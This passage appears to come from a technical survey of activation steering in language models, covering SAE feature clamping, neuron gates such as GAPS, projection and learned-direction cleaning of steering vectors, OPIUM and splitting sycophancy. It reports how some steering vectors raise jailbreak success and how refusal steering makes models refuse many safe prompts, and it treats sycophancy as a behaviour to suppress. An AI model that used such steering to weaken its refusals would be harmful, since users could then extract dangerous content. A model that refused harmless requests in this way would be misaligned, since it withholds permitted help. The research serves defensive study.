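O'Brien and colleagues tested feature steering on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They collected 52 features that were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They clamped each one to 12 on a sample of prompts and chose the feature that raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most. In the main test, they clamped it at every token of every answer:

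| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering also helped against attacks in which another model leads the conversation towards a harmful request over as many as ten turns. Their average success rate fell from 56% to 33% at the higher setting. But the steered model refused most safe prompts and lost about half of its accuracy on exam questions and school mathematics.

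The steered model got more exam questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose answer C far too often. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so needless refusals do not explain the lower scores. To see whether refusal was a special case, they clamped a feature for Western philosophy. This could lower the scores even more than clamping the refusal feature, and it made the model credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from holding a feature at a high value, whatever the feature represents.

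The choice of feature also mattered. Clamping the runner-up to 12 raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points on unsafe prompts and 13 on safe ones, and left GSM8K accuracy at 76.9%. Clamping the chosen feature to 10 raised the refusal rate by 32 points on unsafe prompts and 35 on safe ones. That feature had been chosen because it had the largest effect, but it hardly distinguished safe prompts from unsafe ones.

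O'Brien and colleagues then tried two ways of steering less often. One multiplied the feature's existing value by a constant. The other clamped the feature to 12 only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe. XSTest contains both unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Steering | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
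|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Clamped to 12 everywhere | 94.0% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Multiplied by 100 | 90.5% | 32.8% | 67.7% | 82.4% |
| Multiplied by 250 | 88.5% | 55.6% | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| Multiplied by 500 | 91.5% | 74.0% | 1.8% | 31.1% |
| Clamped to 12 if the classifier flags the prompt | 94.5% | 22.0% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

Multiplying the feature's value here barely changed refusals of unsafe prompts, which were already common, but made the model refuse many more safe ones. Its MMLU score was 1.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers. Multiplication would have left the MMLU score unchanged if the feature had been zero on exam questions, so the feature must have had small values there that the large factor turned into large ones.

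The test may also understate what a built-in gate can do. O'Brien and colleagues describe multiplying the value a feature has before the SAE discards all but the 32 largest values. If they applied the factor before that step, it could have activated features that the SAE would otherwise have set to zero.

The classifier worked much better as a gate. On Wild Guard, it kept refusals of unsafe prompts at 85.9% and cut refusals of safe ones to 9.1%. That test favoured the classifier because the makers of Wild Guard also built it, and because it judged which answers were refusals. The exam scores, which do not depend on those judgements, stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model's or rose slightly.

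### Features that detect and features that drive the output

The Phi-3 study picked its features from those active during a refusal. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show why activity can be a poor basis for choosing features to steer. They distinguish input features, which fire on recognisable words, from output features, which make recognisable words more likely.

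To tell them apart, they first treat a feature's direction as if it were the model's final activation and list the 20 tokens it would favour most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on tokens from this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," and take the best-placed token from the list:

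output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

If that token ends up ranked near the top and has a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. The test takes one run of the model for each feature and needs no labelled examples.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features per layer in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it had no visible effect until the text collapsed into repetitions of "school". A feature at layer 22, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

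This split is a problem for multiplying or clamping to zero, because those operations need both an encoder that detects the concept and a direction that promotes it in the output. A feature with a low input score may still be usable, since an output feature may fire reliably in contexts where its words are about to appear. But a high output score is not evidence that the feature is a good gate, so the operator has to check separately how often it fires on relevant and unrelated text.

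Choosing features by output score improved results on AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model rates answers from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them gives zero. These are the scores for Gemma-2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
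| SAE features, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the published results, but the filter raised the score of their own unfiltered run by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the averages for the other methods include the hard concepts.

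Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired, then matched the feature with the tag that this share predicted best. They kept up to 50 matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the features scored close to AxBench's published result for LoRA and well above the published results for SAEs and difference of means, but prompting still did better.

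Leaving out the output score weakened the results only modestly, so good labelled data may largely replace it. However, the method starts from the features that best match a tag. It shows that some features steer well, but an operator who wants to steer a particular behaviour may find no feature that matches it well. The AxBench scores also don't measure effects on unrelated abilities or safety. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in products.

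### Missing and split features

Feature steering works cleanly only if each concept has its own feature. Jørgensen and Hansen note that an SAE's features need not be complete, and cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Whether a suitable feature exists can therefore depend on which SAE the operator uses.

Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, got mixed results in GPT-2 XL, an older model. A single anger feature was a Pareto improvement over an existing anger vector. But when they passed an existing wedding vector through the SAE, the reconstruction steered slightly worse than the original, so the SAE had lost something that the original vector used.

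A concept can also be spread over several features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), combining features with similar representations steered better than using single ones. In Phi-3 Mini, at least two features were effective for steering refusal. This spread weakens a conditional clamp on one feature, because the other features still represent the concept when that one is set to zero, and the gate misses any input that activates only the others.

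Some features combine concepts that an operator would want to steer separately. When Arad and colleagues amplified a Gemma-2 2B feature whose top token was "contact", the model wrote repeatedly about "lenses". Amplifying another feature, whose top token was "missions", produced "statement". These features seem to represent common phrases as well as single concepts.

### What the reconstruction error contains

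If the operator passes on the reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, the activations change at every token, including those where the feature is inactive, so the method no longer works as a gate. O'Brien and colleagues add the error back, as do Jørgensen and Hansen. Arad and colleagues' formula does not, so imperfect reconstruction may have caused part of the damage in their tests.

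Adding the error back can leave part of a concept in the activation when the aim is to remove it. Suppose an activation extends 5 units along a toxic direction, and the SAE's toxicity feature accounts for 3 of them. If the other 2 are in the error, they remain after the feature is clamped to zero. This is a realistic concern because the error is not just noise. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, cites earlier work showing that much of it can be predicted from the original activation.

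### Forecasting how far a change spreads

Even a perfect edit to one feature stays confined to it only at the steered layer. For a small push, Duan approximates the change in a feature j at a later layer as

change in j ≈ α(sⱼ·d)

where d is the steered direction and sⱼ is the direction to which the later feature is most sensitive. If d overlaps with many such directions, many later features change.

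Duan tested whether an operator could predict this spread before steering. The study added 300 features, one at a time, to the activation at the final token of short Wikipedia texts in each of four models, then measured stability and spread. Stability was the average similarity, ignoring sign, between the change in word scores in each text and the average change. Spread was the number of later features that moved by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the change in word scores.

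The predictors needed no steering. They included how closely a feature's direction is surrounded by others (crowding), how often the feature fires with others, and how strongly its direction favours or disfavours words. In all four models, they forecast the side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature fired. Duan then used the forecasts to choose "clean" and "messy" features among ones that the predictor had not seen, and steered with both groups on new texts:

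| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The forecasts helped with both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama, the features chosen as clean had about a quarter less spread but were no more stable. Their stability was 0.22, so even these features changed the word scores in very different directions from one text to the next.

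The best predictor also differed between models. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2 small, the direct effect on word scores best predicted spread in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the feature's encoder direction best predicted stability in Gemma. An operator therefore cannot apply one model's rule to another. Fitting a new forecast requires steering a few hundred features first, which is worthwhile only when there are many more to screen.

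The SAE differed along with the model, so these results cannot separate the effect of one from the other. On Llama, Duan also tried an SAE with four times as many features. The forecasts still worked, but using them to choose features helped less reliably. Duan counted changes in features, not in behaviour, so less spread does not guarantee better exam answers or safer refusals.

### Crowded and isolated features

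Crowding affects how strongly a feature must be steered, as well as how far the effect spreads. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest α for each feature that raised refusals by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this α with the feature's neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between its direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

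Crowded features generally needed a smaller steering strength, α. The rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, but only −0.19 to −0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it weakened near the final layers of the Gemma models. An operator can use the sign of the correlation to choose which features to try first, but not to predict the right strength.

Khan and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring features. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, steering one with α = 5 also pushes 2 units along the other. Steering a crowded feature therefore also steers its neighbours, which strengthens the effect if they promote the same behaviour. In Gemma-2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of other features.

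The same explanation suggests that the push along the neighbours is a side effect when they represent something else, and a small α does not guarantee a small side effect. Khan and colleagues did not measure effects on other behaviours, but Duan's results for GPT-2 small suggest that the risk is real, since crowded features there changed more features in the later layer. An operator should compare crowded and isolated features at α values that produce equal effects, rather than at the same α.

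Qwen3-8B was an exception. Its crowded features were more likely to fall short of the 10-point rise at every tested strength, and among the features that reached it, crowding made no difference. The measurements are also somewhat rough, because the refusal counter looked for set phrases such as "I cannot" and found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

### How GAPS chooses neurons

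An operator who already has a working steering vector can limit it to parts of the activation without an SAE. Fereidouni and colleagues do this at the level of neurons, by which they mean the single coordinates of the residual stream. Gemma-3 4B has 2,560 of them. GAPS adds two gates for each neuron to an existing token-level gate g(h), such as CAST or DSAS:

h' = h + α g(h) (m ⊙ p(h)) ⊙ v

Here m and p(h) are lists of zeros and ones, applied element by element like SADI's mask. The list m is fixed and marks the neurons that carry information about the behaviour. The list p(h) changes from token to token and marks the neurons whose current values fit the unwanted behaviour. Because m and p(h) act on individual neurons, GAPS can change the vector's direction at every token.

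**The separability gate.** The fixed gate uses the AUROC, the probability that a neuron has a higher value in a random unwanted example than in a random wanted one. Suppose a neuron's values are 3 and 5 in two toxic texts and 1 and 4 in two harmless ones. The toxic value is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A neuron that doesn't help distinguish the two groups scores about 0.5. A score well below 0.5 is also informative, because the neuron's value is usually lower in toxic texts.

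With few examples, a useless neuron can stray from 0.5 by luck. For N₁ unwanted and N₂ wanted examples, its score has a standard deviation of

s = √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁N₂))

GAPS keeps a neuron only if its AUROC is more than 7s away from 0.5. With 700 examples on each side, s = √(1,401 / 5,880,000) ≈ 0.0154, and 7s ≈ 0.108. The gate therefore keeps neurons with an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

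Those numbers come from the paper's tests on removing everyday concepts. The toxicity tests used 5,000 examples on each side, which lowers 7s to about 0.04, so the gate keeps every neuron whose value falls outside 0.46 to 0.54. More data makes the gate less selective because it admits neurons whose signal is reliable but weak. Operators with a large dataset may also want to require a minimum difference.

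**The posterior gate.** The second gate assumes that a neuron's values follow a normal distribution in unwanted examples and another in wanted ones. It opens only if the current value is more probable under the unwanted distribution. In this invented example, all standard deviations are 1, and α g(h) = 1:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in unwanted examples | 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
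| Average in wanted examples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector | −2 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Current value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Change with GAPS | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 both separate the examples well, but only neuron 1 has an activation on the unwanted side, above the midpoint of 3. Neuron 3 fails the separability gate. Steering it would have little effect by itself, but steering 2,000 neurons like it would produce a combined shift about 4.5 units long, more than twice the change at neuron 1.

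The posterior gate determines whether to steer a neuron, but not how far. At α g(h) = 3, neuron 1 would move from 3.5 to −2.5, well past the wanted average. The gate can also be wrong when one distribution is wider than the other. If the unwanted examples had a standard deviation of 2, a value of −1 would fit the unwanted distribution better than the wanted one, so GAPS would push it even lower, although it is already far on the wanted side.

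### What the two gates contribute

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on 500 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, with ten answers to each. For every method, they report the lowest share of toxic answers within set limits on perplexity (5%) and MMLU (3%). These are the same limits as in the DSAS tests, but they score MMLU by the average probability of the correct answer. Without steering, 6.52% of answers from Gemma-3 4B and 6.42% from Qwen-3 1.7B were toxic.

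| Neuron gates added | Gemma-3, CAST | Gemma-3, DSAS | Qwen-3, CAST | Qwen-3, DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 3.52% | 3.56% | 4.06% |
| Separability | 2.78% | 2.06% | 3.20% | 3.18% |
| Posterior | 3.06% | 1.26% | 2.16% | 1.86% |
| Both (GAPS) | 2.14% | 0.48% | 2.12% | 2.32% |

On Gemma, 326 of 5,000 answers were toxic without steering, 176 with DSAS alone and 24 with DSAS and GAPS together. Using only the posterior gate left 63 toxic answers, and using only the separability gate left 103. A neuron's current value therefore seems to matter more than whether it is informative in general. A simpler gate, which opened whenever a value lay within the usual unwanted range, did worse than the posterior gate in all eight combinations of model, token gate and task. Many values are normal for both wanted and unwanted text, so the gate has to compare the two.

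The 0.48% result is the best of the eight combinations, and the researchers chose the 7s threshold on that same combination. This probably improved the result only a little, since thresholds from 5s to 9s gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. The last step, from 1.26% to 0.48%, also came with less fluent text. Perplexity rose from 15.3 with the posterior gate alone to 16.5 with both gates, compared with 16.1 for the unsteered model.

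The separability gate did not always help. On Qwen with DSAS, adding it to the posterior gate raised toxicity from 1.86% to 2.32%. When the researchers steered Gemma away from seven everyday concepts, such as babies and football, CAST with only the separability gate left 70% of the mentions that the unsteered model produced, compared with 65% for CAST alone. GAPS left 49% with CAST and 53% with DSAS.

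GAPS did not reduce every side effect either. At equal steering effect, the neuron gates made little difference to Gemma's MMLU results on concept removal, or to Qwen's on toxicity over most of the range. As in the DSAS tests, both capability measures use neutral text, so they provide little evidence about refusals or about text quality while GAPS is steering.

Selecting neurons one at a time assumes that the behaviour is visible in individual neurons. Suppose two neurons vary widely together, and toxicity appears only as a small difference between them. Neither neuron alone would separate toxic and non-toxic examples well, so GAPS would discard both, although a probe that reads them together could detect toxicity easily. An operator can check for this by comparing a probe trained on the neurons that GAPS keeps with one trained on the whole activation.

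## Removing unwanted components from the steering vector

A gate controls which inputs a steering vector is applied to, but it doesn't reduce the vector's side effects on those inputs. To reduce them, an operator can correct the vector itself. The simplest correction is to project out a direction that represents the side effect, much as LocUS and SKOP do within attention heads.

### The projection formula

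Let r be a vector of length one that points towards a behaviour the operator wants to protect, such as refusing harmful requests. The cleaned vector is

v' = v − (v·r)r

In the two-axis example, this turned v = (3, −1) into (3, 0) at no cost in warmth, because the safety axis is perpendicular to the warmth axis. Suppose instead that refusals also tend to sound cold, so that r = (−0.6, 0.8). Then v·r = −2.6 and

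v' = (3, −1) + 2.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.08)

The projection now removes more than half of the warmth. Researchers often rescale the cleaned vector to the original vector's length, which here gives about (2.53, 1.90). This restores some of the intended effect but also enlarges any other unwanted component that the projection left.

### Removing the overlap with refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this correction on difference-of-means vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness. They steered Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and measured attack success on plain harmful requests and with two simple kinds of adversarial prompt.

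On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With adversarial prompts, increases often exceeded 30 points; the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. Larger Qwen models started with lower rates but changed more. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate, while steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Reversing the steering direction roughly reversed these effects.

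To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed against this direction and fell with vectors that pointed along it. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in attack success across the nine vectors in five of the six models. It explained only 2% in the smallest Qwen model, although the link was strong there in the other two tests.

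Projecting out the refusal direction helped much less than one would expect from these correlations. On average, it reduced the changes in attack success by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. In the test where steering affected Qwen 14B most, the average change fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, not only r, and later layers may rebuild a refusal component that the operator has removed. In the first case, similarity to r could still predict the damage well, because vectors that overlap with r may also overlap with the others. The result also fits the finding by Ong and colleagues that low similarity is no evidence of safety, since about four fifths of the effect remains after the projection reduces the similarity to exactly zero.

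The average also treats increases and decreases alike, so part of the reduction comes from vectors that had made the model safer. One of these, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, pointed towards refusal, but it also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

### Learning which direction to remove

The standard refusal direction may not be the best one to remove from a given vector. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore learn a separate direction r for each steering vector, by solving

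minimise the safety loss, subject to effect loss ≤ εₑ and false-refusal loss ≤ ε_f

All three losses compare the model's next-word probabilities:

- **Safety loss:** how much less likely refusal words such as "cannot" become on harmful prompts than in the unsteered model.
- **Effect loss:** how far the probabilities under the cleaned vector differ from those under the original vector, on prompts about the target behaviour.
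- **False-refusal loss:** how much more likely refusal words become on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The limit ε_f is zero, so the cleaned vector should cause no extra refusals of harmless prompts. The limit εₑ allows a small change in the intended effect. To enforce both limits, the method minimises

safety loss + λₑ(effect loss − εₑ) + λ_f(false-refusal loss − ε_f)

and adjusts the weights λₑ and λ_f as it goes. A weight rises while the model breaks its limit and falls towards zero while the model keeps within it, so the operator doesn't have to balance the three losses by hand. The procedure does not guarantee the best possible direction, or that the result meets the limits exactly. It takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

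The main test used vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), power-seeking and self-awareness. These are average attack success rates at α = 1 over the three behaviours and seven tests, one with plain requests and six with adversarial prompts:

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
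| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned direction worked far better than the refusal direction on all three models, and three of the six kinds of adversarial prompt had played no part in the training. Averaging the detailed results for each behaviour gives these changes from the unsteered rate, in percentage points, before and after cleaning:

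| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | +12.3 → −10.4 | +19.6 → −0.6 | +21.3 → +1.5 |
| Power-seeking | +8.8 → −6.1 | +12.8 → −3.5 | +1.7 → +0.5 |
| Self-awareness | +10.3 → −10.0 | +21.1 → −0.2 | +9.9 → +0.1 |

In open-ended answers, the cleaned vectors kept an average of 105% of the intended effect on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 14B. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

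Li and Kasneci's finding that the cleaned vectors never raised attack success by more than 5 points holds only for averages over the three behaviours. In one test on Llama at α = 1.5, the cleaned corrigibility vector raised the rate by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 for the original. Training on that model had used strengths of only ±0.5, so an operator who steers more strongly should test at that higher strength.

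On Qwen 7B, attack success fell well below the unsteered rate. Merely removing a harmful part of the vector should return attack success to that rate, so the result also casts some doubt on this explanation of the method. The fall occurred at both positive and negative strengths, whereas a simple push towards refusal would reverse with the sign. The safety loss rewards refusals beyond the unsteered level, so training may find a vector that protects the model in some other way.

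To test the two limits, Li and Kasneci removed them for the corrigibility vector on Llama. The changes below are relative to the unsteered model, and the attack figures differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| Version | Attack success | Corrigibility score (out of 10) | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Cleaned with both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
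| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without the limits, the method would have gained about two more points of safety by making the model refuse half of the harmless prompts. That version would have ranked first in a test that used only harmful requests.

Removing more directions did not help either. For power-seeking on Qwen 7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by a further 2 points but cut the steering effect from 1.11 to 0.49.

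The directions learned for different behaviours were similar but not interchangeable. On Qwen 7B, a sycophancy vector raised the attack success rate by 10.6 points. Removing the average of the three directions learned for the other behaviours reduced this increase to 4.7 points, while removing the direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level. An operator with several vectors therefore has to learn a separate direction to remove from each one.

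### Fitting a new vector to two references

Projection can only subtract from the existing vector. OPIUM, from Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, starts from the existing vector but can turn it in any direction. It needs two sets of prompts. On the first, the new vector should have the same effect as the original. On the second, where the original does harm, the model should behave as if unsteered. The method minimises

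‖z(v) − z(original vector)‖² on the first set + λ‖z(v) − z(no steering)‖² on the second set

Here z is the activation at the last token, a few layers after the point of steering, and λ is the weight given to the second set of prompts. OPIUM restores the vector's original length after every training step, so it cannot reduce the harm by steering less. The operator adds the same vector to both kinds of prompt, so the method relies on finding a direction that affects the later layers strongly on the first set and weakly on the second. In the main test, 32 prompts of each kind were enough.

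On Qwen2.5-7B, a corrigibility vector raised attack success from 28.7% to 45.0%. Aravindan and colleagues report that OPIUM brought it below the unsteered rate when they compared activations at two of the four layers they tried, with rates across the four ranging from 26.6% to 34.1%. They have no principle for choosing this layer and suggest using a small validation set. On Llama-3.1-8B, every layer they tried for corrigibility brought the rate below the unsteered 25.6%, to between 16.9% and 19.7%. All these tests used plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé found that such tests can miss a loss of safety under adversarial prompts.

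OPIUM can also make a refusal vector more selective. In that case, the new vector should match the refusal vector on harmful prompts and no steering on harmless ones:

| Model | Vector | Harmless prompts answered in full | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| | Refusal | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| | OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| | Refusal | 39.0% | 15.3% |
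| | OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, OPIUM lost almost three quarters of the safety gain, but the model answered more harmless prompts than it did without steering. Scaling down the original vector probably would not achieve that. On Llama, OPIUM kept half of the safety gain and more than half of the side effects. Halving α might have worked as well, but the paper does not compare it with OPIUM.

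The references can also conflict with the goal of steering. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of a vector that makes a model answer in another language. The unsteered model refuses harmful requests in English, so matching those refusals would pull the vector back towards English.

### Splitting a target that is too broad

Some unwanted effects arise because the operator's examples combine several behaviours under one name. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three behaviours that a sycophancy vector might mix. The first two are sycophantic agreement, such as agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement, such as agreeing with a user who says it is 6. The third is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the answer is right. The study included only questions that the model reliably answered correctly by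 itself, so that agreeing out of ignorance would not count as sycophancy.

They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and measured how steering with it changed all three behaviours. In each cell, the first number is the change in the target behaviour and the second is the larger of the changes in the other two, in percentage points. Both are averages over all the layers they steered.

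| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

In every case, steering changed the target behaviour several times as much as the other two. Steering stayed selective on Qwen3-30B after the researchers projected the directions for the other two behaviours out of each vector. An operator who wants less flattery can therefore steer against praise alone, instead of using a general sycophancy vector that may also stop the model from agreeing when the user is right.

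The choice of layer affects how well a steering vector isolates the intended behavior. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so a vector taken there would have steered both kinds of agreement together. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07.

The models in the controlled test almost never agreed with false claims before steering, so the test shows that steering can selectively add sycophantic agreement, but not that it can remove it, which is what most operators want. A harder test on TruthfulQA questions started from a high rate of sycophantic agreement. Steering against it had a small but selective effect, lowering sycophantic agreement from 49.8% to 45.3% while genuine agreement barely changed, from 6.2% to 6.0%.

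### Harms that nobody named

Projecting out a known direction, learning a direction and fitting a new vector all require the operator to know the harm in advance and have examples of it. Xiong and colleagues reported that steering a model to write JSON weakened its refusals, which few developers would have thought to protect. Ong and colleagues try to forecast which behaviours a vector will strengthen or weaken before anyone applies it, which could help an operator decide what to protect.

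Another approach is to split the steering vector into components. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* trains a sparse autoencoder on a large collection of steering vectors instead of on ordinary activations, then steers with each resulting direction to find out what it does. This could reveal a component the operator had not suspected, although someone still has to recognise it as harmful.

Two methods do not require specifying a harm. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes how closely the steered activation should align with the target direction, then chooses the activation that meets this condition with the smallest expected squared change along all other meaningful directions. The result depends on which directions count as meaningful and how common each one is assumed to be.

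*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) looks for directions in which a tiny change to the steering vector has a large and erratic effect on the output. It removes the part of the vector along the 15 most sensitive directions, which typically accounts for 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Finding these directions takes about 40 seconds per layer and 12 prompts. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 comparisons of open-ended text. This is evidence that the cleaned vector steers more reliably, but the comparisons scored the intended behaviour and did not measure side effects.

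Cleaning a vector also protects only the behaviours that the operator included in the procedure. Li and Kasneci's training objective did not cover mathematics. At α = 1, the three vectors they tested lowered Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 5.6 to 6.8 points before cleaning and by 6.2 to 7.2 points after it.

### When the wanted and unwanted parts overlap

Sometimes no correction can separate the intended effect from the harm, because both depend on the same component. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives a simple demonstration with vectors built from the model's answers. Projecting out one component consistently weakened steering, because that component carried much of the intended effect. Removing it as a suspected contaminant would have lost most of the benefit.

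Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a more troublesome overlap between sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects, and rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. Operators want to keep the second behaviour. In four models, the two behaviours relied on many of the same attention heads and neurons, and their steering directions pointed partly the same way.

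Training models not to give up correct answers under pressure often made them less likely to correct wrong answers when shown evidence. The largest loss came from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it gave up correct answers fell by 33 points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers when shown the evidence fell by 54 points. Ma and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with activation steering. Making the steering directions for the two behaviours perpendicular before applying them brought only modest gains, which varied by model.

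These results are compatible with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who compared agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one. Those behaviours differ in whether the model's knowledge supports the answer. Both behaviours that Ma and colleagues studied require the model to give up its earlier answer, so they plausibly share more of the same mechanisms. An operator who steers against sycophancy should therefore measure whether the model still accepts a justified correction, even if the vector leaves genuine agreement intact.

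## Choosing, combining and checking a mitigation

The right mitigation depends on what causes the side effect. A gate cannot help when the vector causes damage on the inputs that need steering, and a cleaned vector can still push activations too far. The table compares the six families of mitigation, and its data column lists what each needs in addition to the steering vector.

| Family | What must be true | Data needed | Cost at run time | Largest model tested | Clearest failure |
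|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt gate | Activations differ between prompts that need steering and prompts that don't | Both kinds of prompt (about 8,100 for CAST) | One check per prompt | Llama-4-Scout (CAST) | CAST made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 26 more of every 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones |
| Token gate | The activation reveals the problem before the model writes the unwanted token | Labelled texts (96 sentences for DSAS) | Too small to measure on a 70B model | Llama-3.3-70B (StTP, StMP) | An honesty gate opened on exam questions and cut MMLU from 82% to 66% |
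| Meaning-dependent adjustment | The activation reveals how much steering the input needs, or in which direction | Sample answers (ten per task for CLAS) | A few operations per token | Llama-3.1-70B (CLAS) | One version of SADI cut Mistral 7B's accuracy on yes/no questions from 72% to 49% |
| Head selection | Different heads produce the behaviour and the side effect | Examples with and without the behaviour | None for a fixed set of heads | deepseek-67B (LocUS) | ITI raised toxicity on deepseek-7b by 38% instead of lowering it |
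| Feature and neuron selection | A few features or neurons carry the behaviour and little else | A trained SAE, or labelled texts (1,400 to 10,000 for GAPS) | An encoder pass per token to clamp a feature; a few operations per neuron for GAPS | Llama-3.3-70B (features), Gemma-2 9B (neurons) | Clamping a refusal feature cut Phi-3 Mini's MMLU from 69% to 36% |
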